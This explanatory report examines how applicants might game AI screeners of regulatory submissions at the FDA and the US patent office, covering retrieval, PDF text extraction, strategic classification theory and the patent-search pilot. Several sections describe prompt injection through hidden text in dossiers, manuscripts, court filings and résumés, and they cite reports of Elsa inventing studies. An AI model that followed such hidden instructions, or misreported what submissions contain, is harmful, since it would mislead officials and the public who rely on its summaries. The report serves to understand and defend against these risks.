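# How applicants may game language model reviewers of regulatory submissions

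## What a language model reviewer does and what counts as gaming it

Regulatory submissions are the documents that companies and individuals file with a public authority to obtain a decision, such as the approval of a drug, the grant of a patent or permission to build. A full set of these documents is called a dossier and may run to many thousands of pages. Some authorities now give their staff large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to summarise submissions, check them for gaps and sort them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has an internal assistant called Elsa, and the European Medicines Agency's *Guiding principles on the use of large language models in regulatory science* (2024) advises medicines regulators in the European Union on using such models. A screener is a model that summarises, scores, flags or sorts submissions for an official,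 who makes the decision.

FDA officials told companies at a 2026 conference to expect AI to be used on their submissions and to prepare for it, according to *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* (Turow, 2026), a law firm's account of the event. Companies therefore write for both a human reviewer and an AI screener, and what works for one may not work for the other. An applicant games the screener when it gets a better verdict without improving the drug, invention or building under review.

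### One file, from upload to signature

A hypothetical company wants approval for a migraine tablet. Its dossier includes a report of a trial in which 9 of 300 patients on the tablet showed signs of liver strain, compared with 2 of 300 on a placebo.

The company uploads the report through the authority's portal, where software checks the file, mostly for format and computer security, before anyone reads it. The FDA's tobacco centre, for example, scans everything it receives for security risks and cannot take files that contain macros or scripts, according to the FDA's *Electronic Submission File Formats and Specifications* (2025). The US Patent and Trademark Office goes further by automatically removing hidden items and comments from Word files, according to its *Best Practices to Avoid Common DOCX Warnings and Errors*. A virus scan looks for code that a computer would run, so it has no basis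 for stopping a sentence of ordinary English addressed to a language model.

Next, software extracts the text from the file, though some systems work from pictures of the pages instead. The privacy assessment of Elsa by HHS, the US health department, lists "extracted text content from user uploaded documents" among the system's inputs. So the model may never receive the page as the official sees it.

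A dossier can also be far too long for a model to process at once; the tobacco centre's filing software can package up to 150 gigabytes. Many systems therefore use retrieval, in which software splits the documents into passages, compares each passage with the official's question and gives the model only the closest matches. Turow reported that the FDA's acting chief information officer told the conference the agency works this way. If an official asks about liver safety and the software misses the table with the nine cases, the model writes its answer without them.

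The software then combines the passages with the model's instructions in a single block of text, the prompt. Developers can write the instructions once and lock them, so that only the documents change from one applicant's file to the next. The European Medicines Agency gives the example of a tool that summarises committee notes in a set format. Locking the instructions does not guarantee the same answer each time. Steven Musser, an FDA official at the conference, noted that AI outputs can vary from one query to the next.

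The model produces a summary, a score or a flag. Some systems require it to cite the passages it used, but it can still misdescribe them. RAPS, the professional society for regulatory affairs, reported that an FDA official, Walsh, said Elsa "can't hallucinate" (invent facts) when it has to cite documents from a library, which is too strong. Citation also guards against a different problem from gaming, since a summary can be slanted because it accurately reports a slanted passage.

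Finally, the official reads the summary, opens as much of the dossier as time allows, and signs. The European Medicines Agency warns staff against automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without checking it, and suggests asking the model for exact sentences that a person can then look up. In England, planning authorities that use AI to summarise the documents in an appeal must send the originals as well. The Planning Inspectorate's *Use of artificial intelligence in casework evidence* explains that a summary can leave out considerations that bear on the decision. What an applicant might gain from gaming a screener depends on how much the official checks, since a flattering summary of a trial report helps little if the official reads the whole report.

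### Why a model can take text for an instruction

A human reviewer who finds an instruction in the trial report to approve the tablet knows that the applicant wrote it and disregards it. A language model cannot tell as reliably who wrote an instruction, so someone can get it to follow instructions in material it was only meant to read. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

A language model reviewer can follow instructions in an applicant's text because of how it processes its prompt. *Are You Reading the Right Thing? (2026)* explains that software combines the authority's instructions and the applicant's text into one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and that the same layers of the network process all of it. The model then predicts the next token from everything before it. It is trained to follow instructions, and nothing in its design marks where the authority's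 words end and the applicant's begin. Developers can add labels or train the model to give the authority's words priority. Both measures help, but they depend on the model learning a distinction that its design does not enforce.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which people typed database commands into web forms and badly built sites ran them. Engineers solved that problem by sending commands and data to the database separately, so that it could never run a visitor's entry as a command. Language models have no equivalent separation, and the article concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. It advises organisations to make prompt injection rarer and less damaging, and to keep models out of jobs that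 cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models (2026)* proves that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible while instructions and data share one internal representation and nothing enforces a separation between them. The proof doesn't show how often an attack would work on a particular screener, and that rate might be low. A model may ignore an instruction injected into a file, so *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* treats the presence of an injection and its success as separate events. A regulator has reason to care about both, because the presence of an injected instruction is evidence about the applicant's honesty even when the model's summary is accurate.

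The European Medicines Agency warned regulators in 2024 that hidden text in a document can change a model's behaviour, and advised them to make sure they trust the source of their data. That advice is hard to follow for a submission, because the source is the applicant, who has the most to gain from the decision.

### Why the extracted text can differ from the page

The PDF format by design separates how a page is displayed from how its text is extracted. In *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, Liu and Ming (2026) tested seven commercial AI services with specially made files and found mismatches between the displayed and extracted text in all seven. Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana judge whom Techdirt quoted in August 2026, said that if a court's software read words the judge never saw, those words could "bias a summary, skew a compliance check, or nudge a triage system". A screener at a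 regulator also summarizes, checks compliance and triages.

Innocent mismatches are common, however. A scanned page is a picture, so character-recognition software adds a layer of searchable text behind it, sometimes with mistakes. In its *Portable Document Format (PDF) Specifications* (2016), the FDA asks for searchable files, tells applicants to verify that scanned text has converted completely and accurately, and warns that fonts can cause trouble when a reviewer copies text into another program. Tags for blind readers add more text that isn't visible on the page. In *Prompt Injection Hacking*, a July 2026 alert, the American lawyers Bush and Gray therefore recommend treating invisible text as a reason for a person to look at the file, not as grounds for automatic rejection. Automatic rejection would turn away applicants who had done what the FDA asks.

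### From clear writing to hidden instructions

What applicants do about a screener runs from helpful to fraudulent, and the migraine dossier can illustrate the whole range.

Benign optimisation makes a submission easier for a model to read correctly and leaves its content true and visible to people. For example, a company might replace a blurred scan of liver results with a searchable table, or settle on one name for a tablet that had three in earlier drafts. These changes are lawful, and officials have more or less invited them. Turow reported that manufacturers are building their own AI tools to analyse submissions before filing, and the trade publication Clinical Leader (2026) carried advice to run "AI-readiness reviews" that look for ambiguities and gaps. A fair test is whether a careful human reader would also welcome the change. Trying drafts on a model is neutral in itself, because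 a company can use the results to fix inconsistencies or just to pick the wording that draws the fewest flags.

Keeping the wording for that reason alone is presentational gaming, which means visibly changing wording, emphasis or structure only to improve the screener's verdict. The company leaves all nine liver cases in their table but describes the tablet as "well tolerated" at the head of every section. Each number is correct and the official can see every word. Companies wrote flattering summaries long before language models existed, and many lawyers would call this advocacy. Others would call it misleading, and their case gets stronger the more the official relies on the model's summary. There is some reason to think such writing could work, because Musser also told the conference that AI does not judge the quality of scientific evidence. It may report that 100 papers find a substance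 dangerous and three do not, without saying which studies were any good. If a tool counts studies without assessing their quality, an applicant can gain by adding more of them.

An applicant that submits selective or false content changes the facts on file. For example, it reports only four of the nine liver cases, or leaves out a second trial that went badly. Inventing or altering results is dishonest under any system of review. Omission is less clear-cut because no applicant files everything it knows, and the argument is usually over whether the missing material mattered and whether the rules required it. A screener that sees only the dossier can catch a contradiction between two tables, but it cannot detect a trial that the dossier never mentions. Bad data of this general kind does not depend on language models, and regulators already face it. King & Spalding's *5 Open Questions About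 FDAs AI Assisted Review Plans* reports that the FDA's device centre had flagged an alarming trend of it in outside laboratories' tests for device applications.

A hidden instruction is text in a file that tells a model how to judge the file but that people do not see. Suppose the applicant hides a request in the migraine report for a favourable account of liver safety. Even if every figure in the report is true, hiding the request is dishonest, because the official cannot see what is steering the model and so cannot discount it. An instruction in plain view would still be a prompt injection, but the official could read it and draw conclusions about the applicant. Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, argue that concealed text meant to steer a patent examiner's tools is hard to describe as anything but an attempt to deceive.

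*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) reports that after hidden instructions were found in 18 research manuscripts in July 2025, one author defended them as a legitimate test of whether reviewers were following the rules. Lin classes them as research misconduct. Even if that defence holds against a reviewer who should not be using AI, it fails against an authority that has announced that it screens submissions with a language model.

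Hidden text also doesn't always contain instructions. Bush and Gray cite a study of nearly 200,000 real résumés in which about 1% contained hidden injections. More than 90% of those injections were false credentials, such as skills the applicant did not have, and contained no instructions to the software. That leaves fewer than about 200 résumés with hidden instructions, or roughly one in a thousand.

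### What the public record holds

Web and news searches on 6 December 2026, covering drug, patent, planning, permit and tender filings, found no publicly documented case of a regulated firm hiding instructions for a model in a product application. Bush and Gray discuss the risk of this in patent applications at length, including the penalties that would apply, but report no instance of it.

It is unclear how reassuring the lack of recorded cases should be. Much of a drug dossier is confidential, so outsiders cannot search it as they can search manuscripts posted online. An instruction that worked would produce a normal-looking summary, and an agency that caught one might not publish the fact. The lack of cases is almost as consistent with a few firms doing this and nobody having checked as it is with no firms doing it.

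The evidence on hidden instructions therefore comes from other settings where people submit documents that a machine may read. Courts in Brazil and Connecticut have penalised people for hiding instructions in filings. Research manuscripts have also contained hidden instructions, which had reached published papers by November 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026). The largest numbers come from job applications, and the best evidence on visible rewording comes from company reports to investors.

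How far any of this applies to a drug or patent application depends partly on the stakes and on whether the applicant will deal with the same organization again. A single approval can decide a drug company's future, while a job applicant may send out dozens of résumés and lose little if one fails. That difference alone would give a drug company more reason to game the review. But the company also has more reason to hold back, because it needs the same agency for its next products, while a job applicant may never deal with the same employer again. Even a careless file can cause the company trouble. The FDA cautions that a submission with security risks could make it harder for the agency to receive later files from the same submitter.

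Penalties differ just as widely. A job applicant who is caught usually faces nothing worse than rejection, whereas a patent applicant who deceives the office risks discipline and an unenforceable patent. For these reasons, the one-in-a-thousand figure from résumés is a poor guide to how often drug companies would try the same thing.

Settings also differ in whether a person reads the document before a decision is made. A judge normally reads a filing before ruling on it, while an investor's software may trade on a company report before any person has opened it. A regulator's official falls between these cases, because the official has a legal duty to decide but having a summary makes it tempting to read less of the submission.

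## The FDA and the US patent office: how applicants adapt to AI review

The capabilities of the FDA's software have changed a good deal since 2025, and they partly determine how much of a dossier a reviewer still reads in full.

### Elsa from its launch to version 4.0

Elsa grew out of CDER-GPT, a program the FDA's drug centre had built for its own staff. On 8 May 2025 the agency announced that it had completed its first AI-assisted scientific review, and its commissioner, Marty Makary, promised the technology to every centre by 30 June. Elsa went live on 2 June. According to *FDA's AI Launch Raises Training And Accuracy Concerns* (McKay, 2025), staff could use it to help review trial protocols, summarise reports of side effects, compare product labels, write database code and choose sites for inspection.

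The FDA's main claim for the technology was speed. *How FDA itself is using AI*, a briefing by the law firm Hogan Lovells, quotes Makary as saying that in one pilot the AI did in six minutes what normally took a reviewer two to three days. The title of Wagner's *FDA's AI Tool Can Now Review Your Submission in Six Minutes* extends the claim to a whole submission. Hogan Lovells also described pilots in which software scans thousands of pages for contradictions and for data that need an expert's attention. The firm told companies to expect reviewers to query their documents with AI instead of reading them from front to back.

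Early reports on Elsa's accuracy conflicted. One FDA reviewer uploaded test reports, checked Elsa's answers against them and found "only two minor mistakes", according to RAPS (2025). In July 2025 other employees told CNN that Elsa often invented studies or misrepresented research, according to The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system*. Both reports may be right, since the first reviewer asked only about uploaded files. Jeremy Walsh, then the FDA's chief AI officer, conceded to RAPS that Elsa, like any other language model, could invent things when staff used it without a document library.

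Elsa originally ran on Anthropic's Claude. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The FDA then moved Elsa to Google's Gemini. Chew and Yang (2026), in *FDA's Elsa AI Switches From Claude To Gemini*, point out that the consulting firm Deloitte had tuned the rest of the system to Claude, including its stored prompts and the software that finds passages. In a second article, *Elsa's AI Model Migration* (2026), they warn that a new model may retrieve and summarise the same documents differently, and that both models may have processed a submission that was under review during the switch.

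On 6 May 2026 the FDA released Elsa 4.0, which can run custom agents (multi-step AI workflows), analyse data, draw charts and turn scanned pages into searchable text. The same day, it announced HALO, a platform that combines more than 40 sources of application and submission data from all its centres. Before HALO, staff had to upload documents into each chat. The FDA has begun connecting Elsa to HALO so that staff can query the data directly.

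HALO could make some kinds of gaming harder. *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026) gives the example of a reviewer assessing a new implant who can search earlier submissions, clearances of related devices and injury reports at the same time. A company whose new dossier contradicts its old one would be more likely to be caught, if the reviewer asks the right question. The law limits such cross-checking, because, as Turow notes, the FDA may not use one company's application to inform its review of another's. Sridhar Mantha, then the acting chief information officer, told the May 2026 conference that HALO keeps data segmented by centre, according to *FDA officials discuss new AI tool HALO, other applications of AI* (Eglovitch, 2026).

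Elsa 4.0 can also search the web. In June 2025 Walsh called connecting Elsa to the internet "a big security risk". The FDA says the tool is still not connected, because it gets web data through a secure feature. Depending on which sites that feature covers, Elsa's answers may now reflect what a company publishes about its product as well as what it files.

The FDA has an automated framework for testing Elsa's output, REN Bench, which compares language models' answers with the agency's own datasets. Turow's short description gives no scores. Good scores would mainly show that a model handles the kinds of documents in the test set. REN Bench cannot measure how Elsa responds to documents written to sway a model unless the FDA includes such documents in the test set.

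### What officials say about human sign-off

The FDA has said since the launch that its staff make the decisions. A spokesperson told McKay in 2025 that experts "retain full responsibility" for verifying information before the agency acts on it. The May 2026 announcement said that experts verify all inputs, analyses and uses of the output. Tala Fakhouri, a former FDA official who worked on AI policy, told PharmaVoice in July 2026 that she did not believe staff used Elsa for final decisions.

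Complete verification is hard to reconcile with the claims about speed. Citations make an answer quicker to check than to produce, but a reviewer who checked everything behind a six-minute answer would still lose some of the two to three days saved. One employee told CNN that anything staff lacked time to double-check was unreliable. The agency's public statements have also differed from its practice at least once. Turow reports that officials had said the agency did not use AI for enforcement or external communications, yet officials at the conference acknowledged using it in connection with warning letters about promotional material.

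### Where Elsa stands in December 2026

Elsa has lost its main sponsors. Makary resigned on 12 May 2026, six days after the release of version 4.0, and Walsh and Mantha had left by July. Fakhouri told PharmaVoice that it was unclear who now governed AI across the agency. She had noticed that FDA speakers at recent conferences represented only their own divisions, which might mean that each centre was returning to its own AI projects.

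Part of that gap closed in September, when the health department appointed Jared Seehafer as the FDA's first deputy commissioner for technology and AI, responsible for strategy across the agency. Seehafer had previously co-founded Enzyme, which works on regulatory and compliance technology (Edwards, 2026, *Jared Seehafer Named FDA Deputy Commissioner for Tech & AI*), so he has also seen the process from the applicants' side.

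The White House withdrew Heidi Overton's nomination for FDA commissioner in November. On 30 November the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced that Sara Brenner would take over as acting commissioner from Kyle Diamantas, who had called AI a top priority. Gardner (2026) reports in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* that some analysts expect the agency to have no permanent head for the rest of Trump's term.

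The shortage of reviewers probably matters more to an applicant than who the commissioner is. The health department dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 and then rehired some. The agency still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026 (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*), and a lawyer Bilodeau interviewed did not expect the shortages to end soon. Athni warns that cuts like those in 2025 could leave the FDA without enough people to check Elsa's output. A reviewer with too many files has more reason to rely on a summary, so a company has more to gain from influencing that summary.

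Since 16 November 2026, the FDA (2026) has used the term "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "AI" because an executive order requires federal agencies to do so. The new term refers to the same technology and does not indicate how capable Elsa is.

### What two known weaknesses would reward

Steven Musser, who oversees the FDA's research on human foods, told the May 2026 conference that AI tools call for caution because they count studies without weighing them and because their answers vary. Turow's account of his remarks mentions no company that had exploited either weakness, so any description of how a dossier could exploit them is inference.

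A tool that counts studies can favor applicants who file many of them, even when every study is honest. Suppose an ingredient harms one animal in a hundred. A study that gives it to 20 animals has about an 82% chance of finding no harm (0.99 multiplied by itself 20 times). If a company files twelve such studies, about ten will find no harm, and a simple count will make the ingredient look safe. One study of 2,000 animals would be far more likely to reveal the problem, but the tool would count it only once.

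The danger is greatest where a decision depends on a large published literature. Musser was speaking about such decisions, where the FDA uses AI to help judge how toxic a substance is. The decision on a new drug usually depends on a few large trials that the reviewers know individually, so extra papers should have less influence.

Because a model's answers vary between queries, an applicant can gain from wording that makes a finding easier to miss. Suppose the model flags the liver cases in the migraine dossier in nine queries out of ten when they are described plainly, and in six out of ten when the wording is softer. A reviewer who asks once would then miss the finding 40% of the time instead of 10%. Asking three times would cut the miss rate from 40% to about 6% if the answers were independent, but one model's answers about the same text probably are not.

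The same variation makes it harder for a company to rehearse. One favourable result from its own model is weak evidence of the answer an FDA reviewer will get, so the company would need many runs to learn which wording works. The change from Claude to Gemini would also have made some of that work useless. The FDA had told McKay the exact version of Claude that Elsa used, so a company could have practised on the commercial version, though without the FDA's prompts or retrieval software. Chew and Yang advise companies to ask the agency which model is reviewing their submission. Their concerns are confidentiality and a consistent record, but a company could also use the answer to choose which model to practise on.

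### What companies are doing, and how much of it is benign

Within days of Elsa's launch, lawyers were recommending that companies use AI on their own filings. Lisa Dwyer, a partner at King & Spalding and a former FDA official, told McKay in June 2025 that the firm's clients needed their own tools. She did not want the FDA to know more about an application than the company that filed it. A year later, Turow advised companies to find the issues an AI tool was likely to flag and deal with them before filing. This is benign if a company adds analysis that was missing, but not if it only rewords a paragraph until the tool stops flagging it.

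Much of the other advice would have been sound before language models existed. Wagner tells companies to use consistent terms, give clear cross-references and trace each conclusion to a data table. In *Drug developers rethink submission strategies amidst FDA's new AI tool*, Tsang reports that Brandon Rice of Weave Bio, which sells AI software for preparing submissions, recommends removing ambiguous language because it can lead a model to a wrong answer. Fakhouri wants the FDA to disclose more about how its reviewers use AI, so that companies can add labels that help both the reviewer and the software. A careful human reader would welcome all of these changes, so they count as benign optimisation.

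Some vendors sell text written for AI reviewers. Yseop's *The FDA Is Now Using Generative AI to Review Submissions*, a blog post by a company whose software drafts regulatory documents, argues that companies can no longer write brief text around tables and links and rely on expert reviewers to connect the information. It recommends self-contained narratives that a model can interpret without following links. The post is marketing and includes no test on Elsa, but a model that sees only selected passages could well do better with text that makes sense by itself.

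However, self-contained narratives contain more of the company's own interpretation of the data. If the software retrieves the narrative but misses the table, its summary will reflect that interpretation.

Companies also worry that Elsa will find problems where there are none. Laboratory animals develop some abnormalities whether or not they receive a drug, and toxicologists call these background findings. Steven Bulera of Charles River Laboratories, which runs animal studies for drug companies, asked in Tsang's article whether Elsa might flag findings that a human reviewer would accept as unrelated to the drug. He said drug companies had started to bring his firm questions about such findings after filing. The timing suggests that Elsa may have prompted the questions, but nothing in the article shows that it did. Companies have to spend time gathering data and writing a response to each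 question.

Bulera proposes that study directors explain background findings in their reports before anyone asks. This is harmless when the explanation rests on evidence, such as the rate of the same abnormality in untreated animals. But a study director could also dismiss a real effect this way, and a model that does not weigh evidence may accept either explanation. In the migraine trial, the two cases in the placebo group are a fair estimate of the background rate, but that rate leaves about seven of the nine cases on the tablet unexplained.

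Chew and Yang tell companies to disclose "only what is strictly necessary" in communications with the FDA while Elsa changes models. This advice is harder to classify. It is meant to protect trade secrets, and it is lawful if companies still file everything the rules require, but it also gives reviewers and their software less material to check for contradictions.

Most of the published advice is benign, and the doubtful advice is mainly about what to emphasize. The published advice probably makes the industry look better than it is, because no law firm would publish instructions for misleading the FDA.

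A drug company normally bases its American and European applications on the same trial reports, so wording it chooses with Elsa in mind will also reach European reviewers. Besides its 2024 guidance for staff, the European Medicines Agency has an AI initiative called Regulus, which Turow mentions but doesn't describe.

### A patent pilot that shows applicants the results

Companies that file with the FDA have to guess what its model will flag, but the US Patent and Trademark Office has tried showing applicants what its software found before an examiner starts work. To decide whether an invention is new and not obvious, a patent examiner searches for prior art, which means earlier patents and publications that describe something similar. In October 2025 the office launched a pilot called ASAP!, in which an AI tool searches for prior art before the examiner does.

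The tool uses the application's technical classification, description of the invention, abstract and claims, which define what the patent would cover. It searches American and foreign patent documents and sends the applicant up to ten results, ranked by relevance. Borella (2026) adds that the notice includes a search string that the applicant can run. Applicants do not have to respond, but they can amend their claims, postpone the examination, or abandon the application and, according to the USPTO, seek a refund of certain fees.

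The tool gives applicants an early warning. If it finds an earlier patent for half of what an applicant claims, the applicant can narrow the claims before the examiner rejects them. Morgan Lewis' *USPTO Announces Automated Search Pilot Program* (2025) also points out that dealing with prior art early makes a patent harder to attack in court. The office may receive better claims, and applicants may drop some hopeless applications before an examiner spends time on them. The office also collects data on whether automated searches before examination are useful and could be run on a larger scale.

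Few applicants took up the offer. By 16 April 2026 the office had received 169 petitions and granted 76, for a programme with 3,200 places, according to IPWatchdog's *The USPTO’s AI Agenda*. The office had already waived the fee ($450 for a large company), and it extended the deadline to 1 June. One attorney told the site that three of the ten documents in a notice were barely relevant and that the other seven "missed the mark by miles". This complaint concerns only one application, but if poor results were common, they would explain the low demand.

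Showing applicants the results could also teach them how to evade the search. The tool relies largely on the applicant's own words, and the notice shows which earlier documents those words brought up. A company that files many applications could compare its notices, learn which descriptions keep the closest prior art off the list, and describe its next invention that way without making it any more original. No published account of the pilot reports anyone doing this, and a company would learn little from a tool that returns mostly irrelevant documents.

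The pilot's design limits such learning. Applicants have to file the petition on the same day as the application, so they cannot try several drafts on the tool and submit the best one. US patent law also stops them from adding new material to an application after filing. Examiners still search separately, and since at least 2022 they have had an AI tool that uses an application's text to find similar documents. The search string is a weakness in the design, because an applicant who can repeat part of the search may need fewer notices to learn how it works.

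Unlike drug companies, patent applicants also have a reason to want a thorough search. A competitor accused of infringing a patent can search for prior art itself and ask a court to invalidate the patent, so a company that hides a close match from the patent office may lose the patent just when it becomes valuable. That risk matters little to a company that wants a patent only to impress investors or discourage smaller rivals and never expects to defend it in court.

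## Two theories of how applicants respond to a known screener

An applicant who learns how a screener decides can rewrite the file to suit it, and an agency that expects this can adjust the screener in advance. Computer scientists have two theories of this interaction. Strategic classification is about which rule an authority should publish, given how hard it is for applicants to change their files. In performative prediction, the authority keeps updating its model, and the question is whether the model ever stops changing. Both theories deal with numerical scores, whereas a tool like Elsa produces mostly text, so they are better for reasoning about incentives than for forecasting what drug companies will do.

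### A pass mark and the cost of reaching it

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) opens with a school that notices that children from homes with many books do better. If the school admits children on that basis, parents can buy books that nobody reads, and the number of books no longer predicts which children will do well.

One theory models screening as a game with two moves. The authority first publishes a rule for accepting and rejecting applicants. Each applicant then studies the rule and changes its features if it would gain more from acceptance than it would lose by making the change. The authority wants to accept the applicants who deserved it before they changed anything, so it considers how applicants will respond when it chooses the rule.

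Suppose a screener scores dossiers from 0 to 100, and the agency wants to pass those with a true score of at least 70. It sets the pass mark at 70. Passing is worth 10 to an applicant, and each extra point costs 1 in rewriting. An applicant at 63 pays 7 to gain 10, so it rewrites. An applicant at 55 would have to pay 15 and doesn't bother. Everyone truly at 60 or above passes. (At exactly 60 the cost equals the gain. The example counts that applicant as passing, while Hardt and colleagues assume that it would stay put.)

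The agency can correct for this by raising the mark to 80. Then only applicants truly at 70 or above find it worthwhile to reach the mark, which restores the intended cutoff.

Hardt and colleagues prove that a shifted pass mark works when the costs of changing a file are what they call separable. Roughly, this means that each possible state of a file can be given a number, and the cost of moving from one state to another is the difference between their numbers. The authority can then learn a nearly optimal mark from past cases whose right answers it knows. For costs in general the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

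They also tried the method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They guessed what each change would cost a spammer, who loses money by removing a link but can add words almost for free. Their rule beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed only a little and the guessed costs were partly wrong. The spam was real but the spammers' responses were simulated, so the test is evidence that the method tolerates wrong guesses about costs, but not that spammers respond this way.

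The theory normally assumes that applicants know the rule exactly, as *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) points out. Drug companies know much less about Elsa, but Hardt and colleagues warn that outsiders can often work out a secret rule from its decisions.

### Who pays for the higher mark

If the pass mark is 80, an applicant whose true score is 72 deserves to pass but has to spend 8 to do so. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) call the average of this cost over all deserving applicants the social burden. They prove that the burden rises whenever an authority gains accuracy by guarding against gaming.

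The burden on deserving applicants grows faster as the mark rises. Suppose their true scores are spread evenly from 70 to 100. At a mark of 80, a third of them must raise their scores by an average of 5 points, so the average burden across all of them is about 1.7. At a mark of 75, a sixth of them must raise their scores by an average of 2.5 points, and the burden is only about 0.4. The original mark of 70 let in undeserving applicants with true scores of 60 or more, and a mark of 75 raises that threshold to 65, so the agency gets half of the repair for a quarter of the burden that a mark of 80 would impose. Milli and colleagues argue that an authority should usually choose a mark somewhere between ignoring gaming and eliminating it. They also suggest raising a mark gradually, since applicants need time to learn how to game a new rule.

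So far every applicant has paid the same price per point, but in practice a large drug company with its own regulatory writers probably pays less than a start-up filing for its first product. For a prize of 10, an applicant would pay for up to 20 points at a price of 0.5 each, but only 5 at a price of 2.

| Pass mark | Lowest true score that passes at 0.5 a point | At 1 a point | At 2 a point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
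| 70 | 50 | 60 | 65 |
| 75 | 55 | 65 | 70 |
| 80 | 60 | 70 | 75 |
| 90 | 70 | 80 | 85 |

With the mark at 80, a low-cost firm with a true score of 60 passes, while a high-cost firm needs a true score of 75. The agency therefore approves some low-cost firms that should fail and rejects some high-cost firms that should pass. The right mark would be 90 for low-cost firms and 75 for high-cost ones, so no single mark is right for both. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) prove in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* that the errors always follow this pattern when one group has higher costs than another and the authority must use one rule for everybody.

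Subsidising the high-cost firms can leave them worse off. Suppose the agency cares most about not rejecting deserving firms, so it sets the mark at 75. It then subsidises the high-cost firms until a point costs them 1 instead of 2, and raises the mark to 80 to suit their lower cost. A subsidised firm truly at 72 used to pay 6 to pass and now pays 8. A firm at 78 used to pay nothing and now pays 2. The low-cost firms also pay more, or no longer pass. Only the agency is better off, because it approves fewer undeserving firms. Hu and colleagues prove that such cases exist, but not that they are common.

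Milli and colleagues looked for the same kind of inequality in 301,536 American credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. When the researchers raised the lending threshold, the gap in burden between the two groups grew. The difference in scores comes from the data, but they assumed how hard it is to raise a score by one point.

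The screening rule itself can also change how hard it is to raise a score by a point. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) models an authority whose criteria this year affect how hard gaming is for next year's applicants. Something like this may already be happening around the FDA, since announcing Elsa gave software vendors such as Yseop a reason to sell text written for AI reviewers. If those products work, they make each point easier to gain for the companies that buy them.

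### When the extra effort is worth having

In the pass-mark example, rewriting is pure waste. But a company can also raise its score by doing something the agency wants, such as running a missing analysis. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018), Kleinberg and Raghavan work out when a rule can steer people towards useful effort.

Kleinberg and Raghavan use the example of a teacher who grades students on a test and on homework. Suppose an hour of study adds 3 points to each, an hour spent preparing to cheat adds 4 points to the test alone, and an hour of copying answers adds 4 to the homework alone. If only the test counts, cheating raises the grade most. If the two count equally, an hour of study raises the grade by 3 and an hour of either trick by 2, so students study. If instead each trick adds 7 points an hour, half an hour of each adds 3.5 to both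 test and homework, which beats an hour of study however the teacher weights them. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, in general, a rule can reward the wanted effort unless people can switch that effort into tricks and do better on what the rule measures. Where any reasonable rule works, a simple weighted sum works too.

By this reasoning, a screener that scores only the summary of a dossier rewards companies for polishing the summary. A screener that also compares the summary with the data tables gives them more reason to do the missing analysis, because the analysis improves both. This works only if no easy trick improves everything the screener checks. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the theory to applicants who do not fully know the rule, which is closer to the position of a company facing Elsa.

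Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, distinguish gaming from improvement by cause and effect. Improvement raises the true quality of what the authority is judging, while gaming raises only the verdict. Their example is an employer who favours programmers with many contributions to open-source software. This rule encourages improvement if contributing makes people better programmers, but it encourages padding if good programmers merely happen to contribute more, and the employer would see the same correlation in both cases. Miller and colleagues prove that designing a rule that rewards improvement is as hard as finding out what causes what.

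Their definition fits regulatory submissions imperfectly. If the migraine company replaces a blurred scan of its liver results with a searchable table and gets a better verdict, the change counts as gaming because the tablet is the same. But the earlier verdict was wrong because the software could not read the scan. In the theory, the authority reads the original features correctly, and a language model may not. For a screener, the better test is still whether a careful human reader would welcome the change.

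*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) studies single rules that can produce both kinds of response at once. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg, 2026) is the recent work closest to language models. In its model, writers decide how much of a text to leave to an AI and how much to edit afterwards so that a detector does not flag it. Adding a detector can make some writers use the AI more, because if they are editing out its telltale flaws anyway, they may as well use it for what it does well. Other writers hand in worse work because they give up useful help. The researchers also found that words typical of AI writing became more common in research abstracts and then rarer again, as their model predicts. An agency that penalised phrases such as "well tolerated" might see a similar fall in their use, but it would learn little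 from this about whether the dossiers had become more honest.

### Why a higher mark cannot stop a hidden instruction

In the pass-mark example, an applicant's distance from the mark protects the agency. For an applicant whose true score is 40, reaching a mark of 80 would cost 40, and passing is worth only 10. A hidden instruction removes that protection, because hiding a sentence costs about the same whatever the dossier's true score. Suppose it costs 3, including the risk of getting caught. If the instruction works, applicants with true scores of 40 and 5 both gain by using it, and even a mark of 95 would not keep them out.

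Raising the pass mark can even give a deserving applicant a reason to cheat. At a mark of 70, an applicant whose true score is 72 passes and has no reason to hide anything. At 80, the same applicant can spend 8 on rewriting or 3 on a hidden instruction to pass.

The proofs do not help against hidden instructions. Milli and colleagues assume that a better outcome always takes more work, but a hidden instruction takes the same work whatever score the applicant wants. Hardt and colleagues guarantee a result close to that of the best possible rule, but if every applicant can reach any score for 3, even the best rule cannot tell applicants apart. Their model also assumes that the authority controls its own rule. A successful prompt injection changes how the screener judges the file, so the screener no longer applies the rule the agency chose.

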